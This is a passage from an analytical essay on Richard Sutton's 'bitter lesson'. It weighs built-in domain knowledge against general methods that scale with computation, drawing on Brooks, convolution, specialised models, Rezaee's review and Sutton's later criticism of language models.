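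Sutton cannot fully rely on this reply, however. In the same essay, he told researchers not to build in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Convolution builds in an idea about space, and it treats every place in an image alike, which is a symmetry. Yet he counted convolution as part of the modern approach that had won.

Brooks thought it would be absurd to make a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and that doing so would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". The Vision Transformer, which dropped part of this built-in assumption the following year, needed many more images than convolutional networks, but with enough images it took less computation to train than its best rivals. Brooks was right that the assumption saves data, but he seems to have overestimated how much computation it saves.

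Sutton has since moved closer to Brooks on network design. He told Patel that nothing in the standard training algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked.

Brooks also counted labelled data as built-in knowledge. His example was colour constancy, people's ability to see a stop sign as red in almost any light. He described a driving network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do because speed limit signs are white. Developers could collect enough labelled images to teach the network about colour, but Brooks thought this would build in knowledge as much as programming it directly.

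A person can label a photograph "dog" without being able to explain how they know, whereas Lowe had to turn his ideas about edges into an exact formula to create SIFT. Labels therefore avoid the difficulty Shannon saw in turning chess books into programs. But they still take human work, so AlexNet is a less pure example of Sutton's argument than AlphaZero.

Patel suggested that handcrafted solutions scale badly because human researchers are scarce. If AI systems could do the research, their number would grow with computation, and the supply of handcrafted solutions might grow too. Sutton doubted that this would help, because AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, by learning without human knowledge, and he saw no reason to bring in another agent's expertise instead. Even so, the trade-off in Sutton's argument depends on a shortage of researchers' time, which may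 not be permanent.

### What a wrong assumption costs as data grows

Built-in knowledge can also lose to scale for a statistical reason, unrelated to how researchers spend their time. A learning system's error on new examples has two main parts. One comes from having too few examples to set its parameters correctly. In simple models, this part is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so it shrinks as data grows. The other comes from assumptions that rule out the right answer, and more data does not remove it.

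A built-in assumption leaves the system with less to learn, which reduces the first part. If the assumption is wrong, it adds to the second. Suppose a flexible system has an error of 100,000/*n* percent after *n* examples. An assumption that cuts its parameters to a tenth reduces that to 10,000/*n*, but if the assumption is wrong it also adds a permanent 4 points (invented figures):

| Training examples | No assumption | Wrong assumption | Right assumption |
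|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 22,500 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.01% |

With 5,000 examples, even the wrong assumption lowers the error by 14 points. With 22,500 it makes no difference, and with a million it accounts for nearly all the error. Sutton described this sequence. The right assumption never raises the error, but its advantage over the flexible system falls from 18 points to less than a tenth of a point.

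SIFT's disregard of colour resembles a wrong assumption about images, while convolution is closer to a right one, at least for photographs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* gives the example of a QR code, in which a pixel is little help in predicting its neighbours, so an assumption that suits photographs would work poorly.

The statistical argument therefore supports a narrower rule than Sutton's: as data grows, methods built on wrong assumptions fall behind, and the advantage of right assumptions gradually disappears. A commenter on Brooks's post pointed out that designers need knowledge that excludes incorrect solutions without excluding correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to find it. Sutton's case is strongest here. He thought the contents of minds were too complex for people to describe simply, which would make most of their assumptions at least partly wrong.

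Speech recognition, one of Sutton's examples, fits the pattern. Statistical models beat knowledge-based systems in a 1970s competition, and deep networks trained on huge datasets later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Chemistry fits it less well. Cheng, Ser and colleagues (2024) report in *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence for chemistry* that descriptors based on chemists' knowledge of molecules predict well when data is scarce and also work well on molecules unlike those in the training set. Descriptors learned from data usually need far more data than a typical experiment provides, and cheaper computation does not lower the cost of laboratory measurements.

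### The choice of famous successes

Deep Blue and AlexNet are well known because they won. A researcher who built in knowledge and kept a modest lead for 30 years would not have become famous, and neither would one who scaled up a general method and failed. If scale and built-in knowledge each won in half of all fields, but a win for scale were four times as likely to become famous, 80% of the famous cases would be wins for scale. Anyone who generalized from those cases would wrongly conclude that scale usually wins.

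Both fields also suited general methods. Chess has exact rules, image recognition had a large labelled dataset, and both had clear measures of success. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that computation and general methods keep winning but asked for which problems this holds. Many problems have no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and neither case provides evidence about those.

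Sutton's defenders can point out that he cited whole histories, such as the decades of work on speech and Go, and that a biased choice of fields does not change what happened within them. This is a good defence of his account of the past, but it gives less support to his prediction about other fields, especially as he set no time limit. A fair test would choose the fields before anyone knew the results and fix a date for checking them. Yousefi and Collins sampled papers at random, but from computer vision, a field that AlexNet had already made famous.

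### Specialised systems with little domain knowledge

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) separate Sutton's argument from the idea of one system that does everything, which people often take it to support. They accept that methods that scale with computation tend to beat methods based on domain knowledge, but they still expect the best system for a task to be one that concentrates on it. As scaling continues, they write, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, though the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

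One argument for specialization is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. Another is that resources are limited. A network trained on unrelated tasks has to share its parameters among them, and training for one task can make it worse at another.

The theorem is the weaker reason because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about may have enough in common for one method to do well on most of them. The argument from limited resources fits the evidence from chess, where small networks trained only on chess play much better than general language models with far more parameters.

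AlphaZero is probably the clearest example of the distinction between a general method and a general system, since its designers gave it almost no chess knowledge but trained it for chess alone. Patel, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, made a similar point to Sutton about MuZero, a later DeepMind program. He said it was a general way of training systems that each played one game, not a single system that played them all. Sutton answered that its designers had not been trying to build one agent for every game.

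Goldfeder and colleagues rely most on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, but it is a less clean example. They attribute its success to design choices as well as task-specific training. Some of those choices may have relied on knowledge about proteins, so AlphaFold's success does not show how much specialisation alone contributed.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers to assess whether language models can replace specialised ones. The papers cover nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, images and proteins. A graph is a network of connected points, such as the atoms in a molecule. Listing the points in a different order does not change its meaning, and researchers can design a specialised model so that the order never affects its answer. An ordinary language model reads the points in sequence, so its answer may change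 with the order, even if it can explain that the order should not matter.

Rezaee found that language models competed with specialised ones on some tasks, such as predicting from a few examples, but found no evidence that they could replace specialised models in general. In one study, changing only how the same graph was written as text changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, researchers removed the language model from three well-known systems for predicting time series, and the much smaller models that remained did as well or better. Rezaee also describes protein researchers who found sequences alone insufficient and then added information about the protein's shape.

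According to Rezaee, the field lacks a controlled experiment that directly measures the remaining gap. Existing comparisons often give the two kinds of model different information, use test questions that the language model may have seen in training, or let an outside tool do the important calculation. The review is also limited because Rezaee selected the papers alone, and a check with a second rater found only moderate agreement.

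The review gives evidence against the claim that language is a universal way to handle data, but Sutton made a different claim. TabPFN, one of the review's strongest alternatives to language models, learns mainly from a huge number of artificial prediction tasks. It contains little design specific to one kind of data, so a model like it is still a general learning method when it outperforms language models.

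### Sutton's later criticism of language models

Sutton has become one of the best-known critics of language models, which many people cite as proof of his essay. In 2025 he questioned whether they follow the bitter lesson, partly because the supply of human text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he told Patel that this would be another instance of the lesson.

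He also argued that a language model has no goal and therefore no way to find out whether what it said was right, whereas a chess program that learns by playing finds out at the end of each game whether it won. He said in the interview that supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples of correct answers, does not happen in nature. AlexNet learned in exactly that way. If relying on human text counts against language models, relying on the human labels in ImageNet ought to count against AlexNet too, which is close to what Brooks argued in 2019.

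He has held to this position since. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered a lecture he gave there in May and described his view that large-scale training on text is a "dead end" for superintelligence. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports his complaint that developers put knowledge into current models at design time instead of letting the models discover it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

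Patel gave the most developed reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agreed that human data is limited and that current models do not learn while people use them, but he argued that imitating people and learning from results work well together. Developers have trained language models on problems with checkable answers until the models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel thought this would have been impossible without first training them on human text.

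Patel's best evidence comes from Go. AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaZero did not. AlphaZero was better, but both played better than any person. Patel concluded that human data need not be harmful, but that it stops helping much with enough scale. The statistical argument gives the same result for an assumption that is roughly right.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disputed Sutton's comparison with animals. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argued that animals do not learn everything from their own experience, because evolution has already equipped them with much of what they need. This counts against starting from nothing, but less clearly against Sutton's essay. Sutton objected to people building their own discoveries into AI systems, whereas evolution found what animals are born with by something much closer to search.

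Patel has also moved toward Sutton on one point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described companies that build practice environments to teach language models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if AI were close to learning as people do. People choose the skills and design the exercises, much as Benjamin looked for gaps in Deep Blue's chess, but the model still learns by practising.
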